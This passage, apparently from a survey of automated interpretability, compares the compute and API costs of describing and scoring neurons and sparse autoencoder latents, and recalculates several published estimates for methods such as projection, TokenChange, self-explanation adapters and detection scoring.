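Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that projection and TokenChange require no more than two inference passes. This is true for one latent if a batch of 32 prompts counts as one pass, since TokenChange needs one normal pass and one steered pass. But each additional latent needs its own steered pass, because steering two latents at once would mix their effects. In contrast, a single pass over a corpus can collect activation examples for all the latents.

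Their cost appendix estimates the operations needed to describe every feed-forward neuron in Gemma 2 2B, about 240,000 in total. For activating text, it assumes Neuronpedia's sample of 25,000 passages of 128 tokens. The last column recalculates each figure with two operations per parameter and a separate steered run for each neuron:

| Method | Published estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 3.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
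| Projection | 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| TokenChange | 9.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

The published estimate for TokenChange looks too low, since it is even lower than the one for projection. At the appendix's rate of about 12 billion operations per token, it covers only about 8,000 tokens, enough for eight neurons at most. It seems to count a handful of passes in total instead of one set per neuron. The appendix also assumes six operations per parameter for each token, which is the usual rule for training a model, while running one takes about two.

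After both corrections, projection still takes about 46 times less compute than activating text, but TokenChange takes about 100 times more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' conclusion that both methods save two to three orders of magnitude is therefore only partly right, because projection saves slightly less than that and TokenChange saves nothing at this scale.

They add that the difference grows to seven or eight orders of magnitude with a corpus the size of the Pile. That is plausible for projection, but the common pipelines search far less text. They also expect sparse autoencoder latents to increase the compute for each method about tenfold, leaving the ratios the same. But the ratios should change, because projection's compute grows in proportion to the number of latents, while running the model over the corpus takes a fixed amount of compute and only the encoding takes more.

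### What the explainer calls cost

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing a million latents from activating text would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its headline estimates for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents were $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The Llama and Claude totals seem to include testing each description on five examples, since at $3,400 per million, the descriptions alone would cost about $5,100 with Claude.

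Paulo and colleagues later put the cost of explaining a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B at $200, which looks low. Their explainer reads 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, or 1,280 tokens before any instructions. At the roughly $0.34 per million tokens that their scoring costs imply, the passages alone would cost more than $400.

At the rate in the worked example and with EleutherAI's token counts, a million descriptions would cost $111, or about half that with the discount both companies offer for batches of requests that can wait. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $4,450 before the discount. These figures date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, according to a post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026). The same million descriptions would have cost about $1,140 before the cut and $230 after it. With GPT-6 Luna, the model's successor,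 they would cost about half as much as they did after the cut.

It is unclear how much a stronger explainer model improves the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, though they had tuned their prompts for Llama. In *SAEExplainer*, the labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the default labels, but the two sets may differ in other ways besides the model that wrote them.

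Letting the explainer reason before it answers can cost more than the rest of the call. The $111 figure is based on 30 output tokens per latent, and another 500 tokens of reasoning for each would add $250. Paulo and colleagues tried adding reasoning with Llama and saw no significant improvement in quality.

Writing several candidate descriptions and keeping the best costs even more. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Transluce's pipeline, which writes 25 candidates and scores each by simulation, costs about $0.046 per neuron. That is about $21,000 for the 458,752 neurons described, or $46,000 per million. Transluce reached this price only after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to do the simulation, because prompting a larger one was too slow. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, the extra steps raised the input score by only 4 points.

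Explaining latents with an agent is also expensive. DAFI uses about 160 times as many language model tokens as TokenChange, which would raise the cost per million latents from $45 to about $7,000.

### Training a model to read vectors

Training an adapter or fine-tuning an explainer adds a fixed amount of compute, regardless of how many latents it then explains. Pepper and colleagues say that training an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 10 GPU-hours, but they also list training times of 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs, which is 27 to 45 GPU-hours. For models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they list 4 to 6 hours on one GPU.

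At $2 an hour, even 45 GPU-hours of training would cost only $90. Spread over a million latents, that is less than a hundredth of a cent each. Over a thousand latents, it is 9 cents each, which is hundreds of times the price of a cheap explainer call. Training therefore makes sense for large dictionaries, or for a reader that many people will reuse.

For a million latents, using the adapter takes more compute than training it. Pepper and colleagues generate six candidate descriptions per latent. At their measured speed, doing this for a million latents would take about 22 GPU-hours with the 8B model, and about 200 with a 70B model if the time grows in proportion to model size.

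The training labels cost nothing if Neuronpedia already has them. A researcher starting from scratch has to run the model over a corpus and generate extra labels, because many will be too poor to use. If 5 to 10% of latents pass a filter like Meng and colleagues' at layer 31, getting 12,000 good labels means describing 120,000 to 240,000 latents. The descriptions would cost $13 to $27 at the cheap rate, plus the cost of the calls that judge them. A smaller set may be enough, since Meng and colleagues got most of their improvement from the first 1,500 labels. But their method trains the layers after the insertion point, so explaining a million latents spread over every layer could require a new explainer, with new labels, for each layer.

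Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on about 840,000 descriptions of Wikipedia topics, which cost about $300 to generate with Claude Sonnet. This method needs neither labelled latents nor the corpus pass. The better adapter was not trained on Llama Scope latents, but 39% of the texts written from its descriptions of them activated the latent, compared with 37% for the existing labels and 30% for untrained self-explanation. Its descriptions were poor at identifying the passages where a latent is active, with a detection F1 of 0.52, below 0.58 for untrained self-explanation and 0.72 for the labels.

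### Scoring can cost more than explaining

To score one description by detection on 100 passages, the judge has to read about 17,000 tokens, compared with the thousand or so that an explainer reads to write it. Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of each score in 2024. Scaled up to a million latents, their figures are:

| Score | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,900 | $55,000 |
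| Fuzzing | $6,800 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

Detection with Llama cost about 30 times their estimate for explaining, or about 13 times if explaining actually cost over $400. At the rate in the worked example, detection would cost about $1,800, still 16 times as much as the descriptions. About 70% of the judge's input repeats between calls, so discounts for repeated input could reduce the cost of detection where they apply.

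Detection also makes the corpus pass necessary again. The generation score avoids that pass but requires generating a lot of new text. In Pepper and colleagues' study, generation scoring took about 72 GPU-hours, compared with 50 to 80 for training all their adapters.

For a million latents, the imbalance between scoring descriptions and writing them would be larger. Generating ten 50-token texts for one description per latent takes 500 million tokens, or about 90 GPU-hours at the speed measured for the 8B model. Scoring all six candidates for each latent to pick the best would take about 550 GPU-hours, 25 times as long as writing them. Choosing an injection scale for every latent by generation score would therefore use up most of the GPU time that self-explanation saves.

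A random sample of 1,000 latents is enough to estimate a method's pass rate to within about 3 percentage points, and detection on that sample costs less than $2 at the cheap rate. Scoring the whole dictionary is necessary only to find out which individual descriptions are wrong.

For that purpose, Paulo and colleagues suggest starting with a cheaper score that uses a small embedding model to measure how similar a description is to activating and non-activating passages. This would cost about $500 per million latents. But the score's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection, so it would miss many bad descriptions and flag some good ones.
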